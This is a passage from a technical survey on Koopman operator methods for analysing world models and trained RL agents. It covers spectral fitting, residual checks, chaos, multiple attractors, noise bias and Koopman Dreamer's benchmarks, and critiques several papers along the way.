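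Feedback can bias a fit even when u is not an exact function of x. *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation* (Dahdah and Forbes, 2023) compares a direct and an indirect approach to this problem. The direct approach treats the controller's outputs as independent inputs. If a disturbance lasts for several steps, the controller reacts to it while it is still affecting the state, so part of the disturbance's effect is included in the fitted effect of the action. The indirect approach fits the system and controller together, with the external target signal as the input, then uses the known controller to recover the system's own matrices. Dahdah and Forbes fit the combined system and the system alone at the same time, and tested their method on a simulated oscillator and a real inverted pendulum, which would fall over without control.

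Dahdah and Forbes also warn that regularisation can make an unstable system look stable. In the example, if the actions are independent of the state, a ridge penalty equal to a tenth of the state's variance reduces the estimated eigenvalue from 1.1 to exactly 1. Held-out prediction errors can also diverge for an unstable system even if the fitted model is accurate, so they measure the forecast error with the controller running.

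Ignoring actions can also add modes. *BRAID* (2025), a method for modelling brain activity, includes measured inputs because their dynamics could otherwise be mistaken for the system's own. If an agent repeatedly goes left for ten steps and then right for ten steps, a fit with time delays but no actions will contain an oscillation with a 20-step period. This oscillation comes from the agent's actions, and the world model might not oscillate under different ones.

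### Averages under a random policy

Many policies draw their actions at random from probabilities π(u | x). The Koopman operator then averages over the actions as well as over the model's own random draws:

```
(𝒦f)(x) = Σᵤ π(u | x) · E[ f(x′) | x, u ]
```

An average over rollouts can grow even when a typical rollout shrinks. Suppose x′ = (0.9 + 0.5u)x, and the policy picks u = 1 or u = −1 with equal probability, so each step multiplies x by either 1.4 or 0.4. The average factor is 0.9, which makes x an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.9. The average squared factor is 1.06, so x² is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1.06. A typical rollout shrinks by about 25 percent per step, because one step of each kind multiplies x by 0.56. The mean square grows because of rare rollouts in which 1.4 comes up unusually often. An analyst whose dictionary contains only x would miss this growth.

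In *Infinitesimal Operator World Models*, Hoischen, Bevanda and colleagues (2026) build a world model directly from such averages. They work in continuous time, where the generator gives the expected rate of change of each observable. Their generator has a part that doesn't depend on the action, which includes the effect of noise, and a part that is linear in the action. Substituting a policy π(s) for the action produces a new generator, so one learned model can serve many policies, with a different spectrum for each.

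The policy's value also depends on the spectrum under that policy. If 𝒢 is the generator under the policy, r the reward and ρ the discount rate, Hoischen and colleagues write the expected total discounted reward as V = (ρ − 𝒢)⁻¹r. If r is an eigenfunction of 𝒢 with rate μ, this reduces to V = r/(ρ − μ). With ρ = 0.1, V is 5 times the current reward if the reward fades at rate μ = −0.1, but only 0.91 times if μ = −1. The slow modes that matter for the agent's value are therefore those of the model and policy together, which can differ greatly from those under zero action.

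### Trained agents on three control tasks

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (Redman, 2026) fits the linear control form to the behaviour of agents during training with PPO and A2C, two common algorithms for improving a policy from rewards. The tasks are CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright; Acrobot, where it applies torque to the joint of a two-link arm to swing the free end above a line; and LunarLander, where it fires engines to land a spacecraft.

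| Task | State variables | Actions | Training epochs (checkpoint interval) | Longest trial | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 1,000 (200) | 200 steps | 4 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 3 | 10,000 (2,000) | 500 steps | 5 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 50,000 (10,000) | 1,000 steps | 5 |

Redman trained 25 models per setting and sampled 100 new trials from each model at every checkpoint. He added time delays to the recorded states, gave each action its own 0-or-1 input and fitted A and B with DMDc. Every fit had a mean squared reconstruction error below 0.01.

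For each fit, Redman computed the largest absolute eigenvalue of A and a measure of controllability. A system is controllable if some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other. For an n-dimensional linear system, this holds exactly when the matrix (B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B) has rank n. Its successive blocks show how an action's effect spreads through the state over time. If a sliding puck's state is (position, velocity) and a push changes only the velocity, B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1), so the rank is two and pushes can control the position as well. Redman's measure is the rank divided by its maximum, n, so 1 means fully controllable.

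In CartPole, the PPO agents earned more reward than the A2C agents after the first 200 epochs, and their largest eigenvalue was closer to 1 in absolute value. The controllability rank rose similarly for both algorithms. In Acrobot, A2C reached a reward of about −300 within 2,000 epochs while its largest eigenvalue fell rapidly. PPO started more slowly but eventually overtook A2C, and its eigenvalue fell further and its rank rose more. In LunarLander, PPO earned more reward and had smaller eigenvalues and higher ranks, while A2C's eigenvalues and ranks stopped improving early in training.

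The reward of A2C agents on CartPole stayed fairly flat for 1,000 epochs, but towards the end the largest eigenvalue was falling and the controllability rank was rising. Redman took this as a sign of coming improvement and trained the agents for another 1,000 epochs. The reward began to rise, with a large gain by epoch 1,600. He suggests that the two measures could serve as hidden progress measures, which change before the reward does.

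This observation is promising, and Redman tested it by extending the training, but it is one case, averaged over 25 models. A stronger test would check whether the models whose measures changed first were also the first to improve, and whether simpler statistics, such as the spread of the pole's angle, also changed before the improvement. Both measures depend on A, so their agreement doesn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

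Redman also uses "stability" inconsistently. He describes a fall in the largest eigenvalue as greater stability in LunarLander, but as less stable, transient behaviour in Acrobot. For a linear system, the fall is a move towards stability in both cases. The labels seem to follow from what each task requires, since a lander should descend steadily and an Acrobot arm has to swing up and finish. An analyst therefore can't tell from the direction of change whether an unfamiliar agent is improving without already knowing what kind of motion the task needs.

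Reading A as the dynamics without control has a deeper problem. The physics of each environment stays the same throughout training, so a fit that fully separated the physics from the actions would give the same A at every checkpoint. With the standard CartPole settings, a pole left alone near upright has an eigenvalue of about 1.08, and its tilt doubles roughly every nine steps. Good agents keep the pole in this region, yet their fitted eigenvalues were closer to 1. One possible reason is that A included some of the effect of the policy's corrections. Another is that the truncation in the fit discarded the pole's angle, which hardly varies when an agent balances well. Redman notes that different behaviours reveal different aspects of the same physics, and in a nonlinear environment the best linear fit changes when an agent visits new states. The measures can therefore track behaviour, but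 they don't measure the stability of the uncontrolled environment.

Zero input also never occurs in these fits. A CartPole agent must push left or right at every step, and even LunarLander's "do nothing" action has its own input, which is set to 1. The eigenvalues of A are therefore better understood as describing how the gap between two trials with the same actions changes over time.

Redman recorded trajectories in the real environments, with every state variable visible. For a world model's imagined rollouts, the recorded states would be latent states, and F would change as the model trained. A change in the spectrum could therefore come from the policy or from the model. To separate these causes, an analyst could run several policies in one frozen model and one frozen policy in several versions of the model. An eigenvalue above one might come from an error in the model instead of the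 agent's behaviour, and fitting trajectories produced by the same action sequences in the real environment would help show which. The analyst could also choose the actions freely, which would reduce the kind of confounding found in Redman's data.

### Comparing driven systems with InputDSA

To compare two agents or two versions of a world model, it makes sense to compare A and B together. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, do this with the controllability matrix K = (B, AB, A²B, …), whose blocks show what a pulse of input does to the state after one step, two steps and so on. Because two networks can represent the same motion in rotated coordinates, they search for the rotation or reflection C that best aligns the two matrices:

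```
distance = minimum over C of ‖ C K₁ − K₂ ‖²
```

They then use the same C to compare the A matrices and the B matrices separately. Like the matrix norm, this distance depends on the units of the coordinates, so the states need a common scale first.

Huang and colleagues also address a problem with DMDc when part of the state is missing. An input can affect unrecorded units, which later pass the effect on to recorded ones, and DMDc then mixes the system's internal dynamics into B. Their alternative, Subspace DMDc, estimates the hidden state from past inputs and measurements. They tested it on simulated networks of 20 units, recording two units from each. They then scored how well the distances grouped networks with the same A or the same B, where a perfect score is 1. In one set of simulations, Subspace DMDc scored 0.94 for A and 0.83 for B, compared with 0.68 and 0.19 for DMDc. It also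 gave the best separation over 100 repetitions.

They then compared 15 recurrent networks trained to find the source of a simulated odour plume, treating each network's internal activity as the state and its sensory signals as the input. The five best networks found the source in 20 to 65 percent of trials, and the five worst never did. The best networks responded to input in similar ways, and their responses differed clearly from those of the worst, but the two groups' internal dynamics did not differ significantly. In this task, analysing A's eigenvalues alone would probably have missed what distinguished the successful networks from the unsuccessful ones.

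The method assumes that inputs add to the state, so it may fail when an input changes how the state evolves, as in the bilinear form. It also can't reliably separate A from B when the input is a linear function of the state.

Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, trained agents on top of 100 reservoirs, which are recurrent networks with fixed weights. The subspace method caused numerical trouble, with some distances exceeding a million, so they went back to plain DMDc, which was reasonable because they could record the whole state. They report that the ten best agents on a swimming task had similar dynamics and the ten worst did not, and conclude that the task forces successful networks to converge on similar dynamics.

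That conclusion is too strong for the internal dynamics. Training never changed the reservoirs' weights, and Mai and Clarke had scaled every weight matrix to the same spectral radius. Either the successful reservoirs were already alike before training, or the fitted A depends on which states and inputs each agent encountered. Driving all the reservoirs with the same input sequence would help distinguish these explanations.

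## When are the computed eigenvalues wrong or misleading?

A least-squares fit with N dictionary functions returns N eigenvalues for any recording, even one made of random numbers. You can't tell from the list alone whether the eigenvalues belong to the network's Koopman operator or result from an incomplete dictionary, chaotic motion, multiple attractors, or noisy data. Each of these problems needs its own test.

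### Eigenvalues produced by the dictionary

If a dictionary lacks closure, least squares drops the part of the next values that the dictionary cannot express, and the resulting matrix can have eigenvalues unrelated to the operator. Numerical analysts call this spectral pollution, and enlarging the dictionary does not reliably remove it. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) applied extended DMD to the Duffing oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables. The fit produced many spurious eigenvalues and did not converge as they added functions to the dictionary.

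One step multiplies a true eigenfunction by exactly λ. The residual measures how far a computed eigenfunction g departs from this:

```
residual  =  ‖ g(next) − λ g(now) ‖ / ‖ g(now) ‖
```

Here ‖ · ‖ is the root mean square over the recorded pairs of states. Colbrook and Townsend (2021), in *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems*, showed how to compute it without extra data, in a method they call residual DMD. Extended DMD already needs the matrices G and A. Residual DMD adds a third, which holds the average products of the dictionary functions one step later:

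```
L = (1/M) Σₘ Ψ(yₘ)* Ψ(yₘ)

residual²  =  ξ*( L − λA* − λ̄A + |λ|²G )ξ  /  ξ*Gξ          for g(x) = Ψ(x)ξ
```

The bar denotes the complex conjugate. The method computes the eigenpairs as usual, evaluates this formula for each, and discards every pair whose residual exceeds a chosen tolerance ε. The third matrix is essential, because comparing ξ with K itself would prove nothing: Kξ = λξ holds by construction. If the eigenpair comes from an unpenalised fit to the same data, the formula simplifies to

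```
residual²  =  mean |g(next)|² / mean |g(now)|²  −  |λ|²
```

The residual can be computed by hand in a simple example. Suppose the recorded number is the sum of two independent entries with equal variance, one multiplied by 0.9 at each step and the other by 0.5. The true eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, but the fit gives 0.7. After one step, the mean square of the recorded number falls to (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53 of its old value. Subtracting 0.7² = 0.49 gives a squared residual of 0.04, so the residual is 0.2, which is the distance from 0.7 to each true eigenvalue. If the operator is normal, some point of the true spectrum always lies within one residual of the computed eigenvalue λ.

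This guarantee does not hold for non-normal operators. The earlier example of transient growth, the matrix with 0.9 twice on its diagonal and 10 above it, has 0.9 as its only eigenvalue. Yet if its two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, some combination of them has a residual of at most 0.001 for λ = 1.0. For the general case, Colbrook and Townsend prove only that, with enough data, every eigenvalue that passes the filter lies in the operator's ε-pseudospectrum. According to *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022), the filter also removes eigenpairs corrupted by numerical errors due to non-normality.

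A correct eigenvalue can have a large residual. For the two-variable map x₁ → 0.9x₁, x₂ → 0.5x₂ + x₁², with states spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, the dictionary (x₁, x₂) gives 0.9 and 0.5, and both are true Koopman eigenvalues. The residual is zero for 0.9 but 0.77 for 0.5, because the fit gives x₂ as the eigenfunction for 0.5 instead of x₂ − 3.226x₁². Discarding this pair removes a correct eigenvalue, but it also removes a wrong eigenfunction and the bad forecasts it produces.

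How small the residual must be depends on the claim. If the operator never increases the root-mean-square size of an observable, forecasting g by repeated multiplication by λ gives an error that grows at most in proportion to nε over n steps. Colbrook and colleagues' work and *Beyond expectations* (2023) both contain this result. A residual of 0.01 therefore keeps the error below 16 percent of g's typical size over a 16-step rollout, but gives no useful bound over 100 steps. Claims about memory require smaller residuals. For a normal operator, an eigenvalue of 0.99 with residual 0.005 means a half-life between 46 and 138 steps. With residual 0.05, the data do not show whether the mode decays at all.

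The residual formula needs a correction for models that draw their next state at random. In the two-room example, where the agent changes rooms with probability 0.001 per step, the room label is an exact eigenfunction of the averaged operator with eigenvalue 0.998. But the formula gives a residual of 0.063, because it includes the random scatter of the next label around its average. A world model can be restarted from the same latent state, so the analyst can draw two independent next states and average the product of their errors instead of the square of one. The scatter then cancels, and the residual of the room label drops to zero.

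Colbrook and colleagues applied the filter to monthly satellite maps of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. Only 17 of the many eigenvalues had small residuals. One described the average ice cover, eleven described the yearly cycle and its harmonics, and the rest decayed slowly, with a decay time of 233 months, which an earlier DMD study had not found in the Arctic. This decay time means |λ| = 0.9957 per month, so a residual above about 0.004 would leave open whether the mode decays or is permanent. Colbrook and colleagues therefore had reason to look at the eigenfunction directly, and they computed it separately for 1980–1999 and 2000–2019. They also made 132 three-year forecasts from the verified modes, which did better than extended DMD with time delays, especially at long lead times. This is good evidence that the discarded eigenvalues had been making the forecasts worse.

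### Missing eigenvalues and learned dictionaries

Filtering a matrix's eigenvalues cannot recover parts of the true spectrum that the matrix missed. *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (2025) calls this problem spectral invisibility. Colbrook and Townsend give an extreme example in which the system moves each integer to the next. If each dictionary function equals 1 at one integer and 0 at all others, every finite matrix has only the eigenvalue 0, while the true spectrum is the whole unit circle. With any tolerance below 1, the filter rejects that eigenvalue and returns an empty list.

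One remedy is to test a grid of points in the complex plane instead of relying on the matrix's eigenvalues. At each grid point z, the analyst finds the combination of dictionary functions with the smallest residual for λ = z. The points where this minimum is below ε approximate the pseudospectrum, and the minimising combinations at those points are approximate eigenfunctions.

A second option is to change the dictionary to reduce the residuals. *ResKoopNet* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of the squared residuals over all eigenpairs as a training loss. The algorithm alternates between adjusting a neural network that outputs the dictionary functions and recomputing K by least squares. The constant function and the state coordinates stay in the dictionary, so the network cannot reach a low loss by representing only trivial functions. If every residual reached zero and K had a full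 set of eigenvectors, the dictionary would be closed and would predict the state exactly.

On a frictionless pendulum, whose spectrum fills the unit circle, 300 functions were enough to recover it. Colbrook and Townsend had used 964 functions of an older kind, but Xu and colleagues found that about 460 of those also gave a reasonable circle, so the number needed fell by about a third rather than two thirds.

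The other two experiments by Xu and colleagues are weaker evidence of spectral accuracy. For turbulent flow around an aerofoil, the mode with the smallest residual resembled the pressure field, which the older methods had not recovered. But the constant function always has residual zero, and its mode is roughly the average field, so the method may have returned just the constant function, which Xu and colleagues put in by hand. In recordings from the visual cortex of five mice, the learned eigenfunctions separated six videos far better than three other Koopman methods, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that average firing rates were also enough to separate the videos.

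They also list as limitations the amount of computation required, the dependence on the network's architecture, and the lack of any treatment of randomness. The last matters for a Dreamer-style model because the scatter from its random draws would count towards the loss. Training would therefore favour observables that the draws hardly affect, whether or not they are important to the model.

### Chaos and continuous spectra

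The doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, doubles the coordinate of a point on a circle of length one. Each step also doubles small differences between states, so two states a millionth apart are about a quarter of the circle apart after 18 steps.

Now fit it with the seven Fourier functions eₖ(x) = exp(2πikx), for k from −3 to 3. One step turns eₖ into e₂ₖ:

```
e₀ → e₀
e₁ → e₂
e₂ → e₄     (not in the dictionary)
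e₃ → e₆     (not in the dictionary)
```

The functions with negative k behave the same way. If the recorded states cover the circle evenly, different Fourier functions are uncorrelated, so the best approximation of e₄ or e₆ within the dictionary is zero. The matrix therefore leaves e₀ unchanged and sends every other function to zero within two steps. Its eigenvalues are 1 (once) and 0 (six times). A larger dictionary only lengthens the chains e₁ → e₂ → e₄ → …, and the eigenvalues remain 1 and 0.

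The residual shows that the system does not come to rest within a few steps, even though this spectrum makes it look as if it does. The true successor of e₂ is e₄, which has the same mean square, so the squared residual is 1 − 0² = 1, meaning that the function has not shrunk at all. The map preserves the uniform distribution of states, so the same is true of every function with eigenvalue zero.

The zeros describe how quickly averages over many rollouts settle. Suppose the starting state is uncertain, with probability density 1 + cos(2πx). After one step the density is exactly uniform, so the average of any observable over many rollouts stops changing, although each single rollout keeps jumping around the circle. *Dynamic mode decomposition for analytic maps* (Slipantschuk, Bandtlow and Just, 2019) proves that the fitted eigenvalues converge to the rates at which such averages settle, for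 a class of smooth expanding maps that includes this one.

The spectrum also depends on which observables are allowed. On the space of all square-integrable functions, the usual setting for extended DMD, the spectrum of the doubling map is the entire unit disc. On a suitable space of analytic functions, which are very smooth, it contains only 1 and 0. Bandtlow, Just and Slipantschuk (2023), in *EDMD for expanding circle maps and their complex perturbations*, prove that the fit converges exponentially fast, again to the spectrum on a special space of analytic objects, if the number of sample points grows in proportion to the dictionary size. The zeros are correct for the average predicted reward over many uncertain starts, but misleading about how long a single rollout can be trusted. To measure the latter, the analyst should start the model from pairs of nearby latent states, use the same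 actions and random draws for both, and measure how fast they separate.

Chaotic systems often have a continuous spectrum, a range of frequencies without eigenfunctions. The frictionless pendulum has one too, although it is not chaotic. A finite matrix still has only isolated eigenvalues. As the dictionary grows, they may fill in the range, but they can also miss it entirely, as they do for the doubling map and the map that sends each integer to the next. In such cases, the pseudospectrum from the grid search is a better description than a list of eigenvalues.

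Long time lags can separate a system's true cycles from its chaotic part. As the lag grows, the correlation between current and later values keeps returning to full strength for a cycle but fades for the chaotic part. Colbrook and colleagues used this to extract the eigenvalues of a simulated fluid flow in a cavity at a Reynolds number of 19,000, where the flow mixes regular oscillation with chaos.

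They also proved that no method can be reliable for every system. Their results cover continuous, invertible, area-preserving maps of a disc, and smooth, invertible maps of an interval with bounded derivatives. For either class, no sequence of algorithms that learns from pairs of states converges to the correct spectrum for every map, even with unlimited data, and no randomised algorithm can guarantee more than a 50 percent chance of success. The first obstacle is that averages over the data can converge arbitrarily slowly. The second is non-normality, which makes it hard to tell transients from long-run behaviour.

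Both obstacles disappear if the system preserves volume and the analyst knows a limit on how far apart one step can move two nearby states. If a world model's transition is continuous, its weights provide such a limit, though usually a loose one. Volume preservation is less likely because a trained transition normally contracts some directions, but Colbrook and colleagues can relax this condition in many cases. Their theorems rule out a method that works for every system in a class, but they don't imply that any particular network is hard to analyse. Residuals can still verify the eigenvalues that a fit finds.

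### Several attractors

A robot that loses its balance may end up standing or lying on the floor, and a good world model should include both as resting points. A linear system can have a single resting point or a whole line or plane of them, but never two isolated ones.

Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, state precisely when the problem is fatal. A limit set is what a trajectory approaches in the long run, such as a resting point, a cycle or a chaotic attractor. Their theorem considers a region in which a continuous path connects any two states, and it has three conditions:

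- A continuous lifting turns the motion into that of a finite linear system.
- Every trajectory stays within a closed and bounded part of the region.
- The number of limit sets is finite, or at most countable.

Under these conditions the lifting maps all limit sets to the same place. If there are two or more limit sets, the lifting can't be one-to-one, and no decoder can recover from the lifted coordinates whether the robot is standing or has fallen.

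This is because the starting states that approach a given limit set in a linear system form a closed set, which includes its own boundary. If a continuous lifting kept the robot's outcomes distinct, the starting poses that lead to each outcome would also form a closed set. An unbroken path of poses from standing to fallen would then be divided into at least two, and at most countably many, separate closed pieces, which is impossible. Liu and colleagues work in continuous time, but the argument also holds for a model that advances in steps.

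The equation dx/dt = x − x³ is a simple model of a robot that can be standing (x = 1) or fallen (x = −1), with a tipping point at x = 0. The function y = 1/x² − 1 is an eigenfunction, since dy/dt = −2y. It correctly describes the approach to either resting point, but it becomes infinite at the tipping point and has the same value at x and −x, so it can't distinguish standing from fallen. The sign of x can. Like the label of the two mazes, the sign is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue one per step, but it is discontinuous at the tipping point.

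An unstable resting point can also prevent a continuous one-to-one linear lifting. The Van der Pol oscillator has one stable cycle with an unstable resting point inside it, and Liu and colleagues show that it has no such lifting over the whole plane. Removing the unstable point from the region can be enough to make one possible. For a similar system whose cycle is the unit circle, they give an exact lifting with three coordinates that works everywhere except at the centre.

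A nonlinear system with several isolated resting points can have a smooth one-to-one linear lifting, although many papers had claimed otherwise. Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023) constructed an example in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*. They started with the linear system dx/dt = y, dy/dt = x, dz/dt = 0, which has a line of resting points. They then built a smooth curved surface that crosses this line at exactly two points and contains every trajectory that starts on it. The motion on this surface is a two-dimensional nonlinear system with two isolated resting points and an exact linear lifting. Liu and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out because some of the trajectories run off to infinity, which violates the theorem's second condition. The example does not help with the robot, since Arathoon and Kvalheim note that two or more stable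 resting points still prevent such a lifting.

The theorem also affects learned dictionaries, which are usually continuous. Liu and colleagues prove that any continuous function that separates two limit sets fails to fit the data perfectly once the samples are dense enough and the time step is short enough. However, an imperfect fit can still be useful. Suppose that the distance from a tipping point at x = 0 doubles at each step and that the recorded states are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The sign of x can be approximated by a continuous function that rises steeply from −1 to 1 between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01 and is flat elsewhere. With λ = 1, this function has a residual of only 0.03, because few states lie on the steep part. An eigenvalue near one whose eigenfunction is almost flat in two regions and steep between them is therefore a sign of two outcomes. The errors are concentrated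 near the tipping point, where a controller most needs accurate predictions.

One remedy is to allow discontinuous labels. Liu and colleagues construct a one-to-one lifting of this kind for any one-dimensional system with several isolated resting points, if its solutions exist for all time. Away from the resting points, one coordinate labels the interval that contains the state and the other measures elapsed time along the trajectory. The resulting matrix is the same as the sliding puck's, and both its eigenvalues are one per step, even if every state in the original system comes to rest. So even an exact linear description can have eigenvalues that give no information about how fast the system settles.

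Separate local models are usually more informative. Williams and colleagues suggested fitting each region of attraction on its own. With a world model, the analyst can run long rollouts, group the starting states by where their rollouts end, and fit one matrix to each group. Each spectrum describes the approach to one outcome. The local models don't cover a push or a random draw that moves the robot from one region to the other, so the analyst has to estimate the rate of these transitions separately.

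Dreamer's latent space is a partial exception to the theorem. The discrete part zₜ divides the space into disconnected pieces, so a continuous dictionary function can take different values on different pieces. A label for the outcome is therefore easy to represent if the model encodes standing and fallen in zₜ, but still difficult if it encodes them only in the continuous memory hₜ.

### Noise and missing states

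Suppose that a quantity has the true eigenvalue 0.99 and that each recorded value includes an independent measurement error whose variance is 5 percent of the quantity's own. The errors at successive steps are unrelated, so they add nothing to the average product of the current and next values. They do add 5 percent to the mean square of the current value, by which the regression divides:

```
fitted eigenvalue  =  0.99 / 1.05  =  0.943
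```

The apparent half-life falls from 69 steps to 12. This is a bias, so more data will not remove it. A ridge penalty equal to the noise variance would have the same effect.

Two simple checks can detect the bias. The first is to fit pairs ten steps apart, which gives 0.99¹⁰/1.05 = 0.861, or 0.985 per step, with a half-life of 46 steps. If the half-life grows this much with the interval, the one-step fit is wrong, though a missing observable can also cause this growth. The second is to divide the average product at a lag of two steps by that at a lag of one. The noise contributes to neither average, so the ratio is 0.99.

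This bias comes from measurement error, which is noise that enters the recording but does not affect the later motion. It can appear when the analyst stores rounded states or works with an encoder's output from noisy camera images. A rollout stored at full precision has no measurement error. Random draws inside the model do not cause the bias, because when Dreamer samples zₜ and feeds it into the next memory, the draw becomes part of the state the model uses from then on.

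Noise also limits how finely one can resolve a continuous spectrum. Colbrook and Townsend added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the entries of a test matrix and estimated how an observable's variance was spread over frequencies. With a smoothing width of 0.1 the estimate looked stable, but with a width of 0.01 it showed oscillations that were not in the true spectrum.

Missing states are harder to detect than noise, because every average in the fit, including the residual, is taken only over the recorded states. In the two-variable map, a recording from late in the rollouts contains only states on the curve x₂ = 3.226x₁². On that curve x₂ is multiplied by exactly 0.81 at each step, so the fit gives x₂ as an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.81 and a residual of zero. Over the full square from −1 to 1, the same pair has a residual of 0.83. Likewise, if a policy keeps the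 robot upright in every recorded rollout, no calculation on those rollouts can show how the model behaves after a fall.

Liu and colleagues suggest drawing starting states at random, with a positive probability for every part of the region, to guarantee coverage in the limit. In a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, most random vectors do not correspond to any situation the model has learned, so it is more practical to perturb recorded latent states by increasing amounts and run the model from there. Computing the residual separately for the original and perturbed rollouts shows how far from the recorded states the eigenpairs remain valid.

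### A checklist for a fitted spectrum

- **Residuals.** Compute them on pairs that the fit did not use, and print each one beside its eigenvalue. For a slow mode, compare the residual with 1 − |λ|, since a larger residual leaves the decay in doubt. If the model is random, use two draws per state.
- **Held-out rollouts.** Follow each important eigenfunction along complete rollouts and compare g(xₜ) with λᵗg(x₀) over the full horizon of the claim. Include disturbed starting states and, if the model has several outcomes, rollouts that reach each of them.
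- **Seeds.** Refit a learned dictionary to the same network with several random seeds. Then retrain the world model itself with several seeds and repeat the fit. Differences in the first test come from the analysis, while additional differences in the second come from the models. Match modes by correlating their eigenfunctions over the same inputs, because two unrelated modes can have similar eigenvalues.
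- **Dictionary sizes and ranks.** With the dictionary fixed, add data until the eigenvalues stop moving, and only then enlarge the dictionary or raise the truncation rank. Colbrook and colleagues show that in general the order matters and that no universal rule fixes how much data a given dictionary needs. Stable eigenvalues are not sufficient evidence, since the doubling map gives 1 and 0 at every dictionary size. Their residuals should be small as well.

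## Does a well-behaved spectrum improve a world model's predictions and plans?

An analyst cannot determine from a model's spectrum alone, even if it is computed correctly, whether different eigenvalues would make the model work better. Koopman Dreamer allows a fairly direct test, because its designers choose the range of the eigenvalues before training and can compare several ranges. It predicts better than DreamerV3 on most tasks and usually earns more reward, but the limit on its eigenvalues explains only part of the gain. Other experiments show that a world model can have stable latent dynamics and still produce wrong predictions or bad plans.

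### How Koopman Dreamer updates its memory

Koopman Dreamer computes its next memory from four terms:

```
hₜ₊₁ = clip( A hₜ + B aₜ + H(hₜ, aₜ) + C zₜ )
```

The matrix A rotates and scales pairs of memory entries. For each pair, training adjusts an unrestricted number α, which sets the radius:

```
ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min) · sigmoid(α)
```

The sigmoid function's output lies between 0 and 1, so training cannot move a radius out of its interval. The rotation angle can take any value between −π and π.

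The term Baₜ gives an action the same effect in every state. The bilinear term H makes the effect depend on the memory. H turns the memory and the action into two equally long lists of features, multiplies them entry by entry, and maps the products back to the memory. In the drone experiments described below, the memory has 3,072 entries, each list has 256, and an action has three components. H then has about 1.6 million weights, compared with 28 million for a full matrix per action component.

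The term Czₜ carries the stochastic state, including any corrections from observations, into the next memory. The clip function replaces each entry x with c·tanh(x/c), which hardly changes small values and keeps every entry between −c and c. This bounds the memory, but it can still oscillate or settle at a wrong value.

Li and colleagues also added training losses that DreamerV3 does not have. The model makes multi-step rollouts without observations, and the losses penalise errors in the latent states and the decoded observations, with more weight on later steps. The latent targets come from a slowly changing "teacher", which corrects the memory using the current observation. Any comparison with DreamerV3 therefore tests these losses together with the new transition.

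### An error bound that depends on more than the spectrum

Li and colleagues derive a limit on how fast rollout errors can grow. Compare a rollout h with a reference trajectory h′ in the same latent space that receives the same actions, and let d be the distance between them. One step affects d as follows:

- A multiplies any difference by at most ρ, its largest radius, because A is a normal matrix.
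- Baₜ is the same for both trajectories and cancels.
- H changes the difference by at most L·d, where L measures how sensitive H is to the memory in the region that the trajectories visit.
- The clip function never moves two points further apart.

Two sources of new error remain. If the trajectories have different stochastic states, the term C adds at most ‖C‖·‖z − z′‖, and the model's own one-step error adds at most ε. With δ for the sum of these two, and κ = ρ + L,

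```
dₜ₊₁  ≤  κ dₜ + δ

d_N   ≤  κᴺ d₀  +  δ · (1 − κᴺ)/(1 − κ)        if κ ≠ 1
```

Applying the first line N times and summing the geometric series gives the second line. If κ is below one, the starting error fades and new errors add up to at most δ/(1 − κ). If κ is one, the bound increases by δ at every step. If κ is above one, the bound grows exponentially.

The design limits ρ, but κ also depends on L. The trained drone model has ρ = 0.881. At that value, L = 0.05 would keep the accumulated error below 14.5δ, but L = 0.15 would raise κ to 1.031 and the bound to 195δ after 64 steps. The training loss penalises large entries in B and C but not in the matrices of H, so nothing in the design limits L.

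The bound also treats the difference in z as an outside disturbance. But during a rollout the model predicts z from h, so an error in the memory can change z, which then changes the next memory. Because z consists of discrete choices, a tiny change in h can flip one of them, and the effect can exceed any fixed multiple of d. When the policy picks the actions, they also depend on the latent state, so Baₜ no longer cancels. Li and colleagues add a term for different actions and describe the bound as a local result that does not guarantee global stability.

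### Control tasks and drone navigation

Li and colleagues tested the model on nine simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, each with a maximum score of 1,000. The agents received measurements such as joint angles instead of images and trained for 500,000 environment steps.

| Task | DreamerV3 | Koopman Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 131.7 | 292.3 |
| Cartpole | 856.0 | 873.3 |
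| Cheetah | 596.3 | 692.8 |
| Hopper Stand | 650.4 | 859.1 |
| Reacher | 961.8 | 979.0 |
| Reacher Hard | 948.6 | 987.0 |
| Walker Stand | 957.2 | 982.4 |
| Walker Walk | 881.0 | 942.3 |
| Walker Run | 655.5 | 572.0 |

Koopman Dreamer scored higher than DreamerV3 on eight tasks, though by less than 40 points on four of them. Li and colleagues took DreamerV3's scores from published learning curves instead of training it themselves, so small differences in setup could explain the smaller gains. The gains on Acrobot and Hopper Stand are harder to explain this way.

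Another test measured prediction error after observations stopped. Each model received 32 steps of observations, then predicted the next 64 from recorded actions alone. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over the nine tasks.

| Predicted quantity | DreamerV3, average of 64 steps | Koopman Dreamer, average of 64 steps | DreamerV3, step 64 | Koopman Dreamer, step 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
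| Observations | 0.626 | 0.480 | 0.796 | 0.695 |
| Reward | 0.929 | 0.732 | 1.192 | 1.259 |
| Memory | 0.0379 | 0.0040 | 0.0667 | 0.0070 |

The error in the memory falls by 89 percent, but this is weak evidence of better prediction because each model learns its own latent coordinates. A model whose memory values are ten times smaller would have an error a hundred times smaller without predicting anything better. Li and colleagues therefore treat the observation error as stronger evidence. It is 23 percent lower on average and 13 percent lower at step 64.

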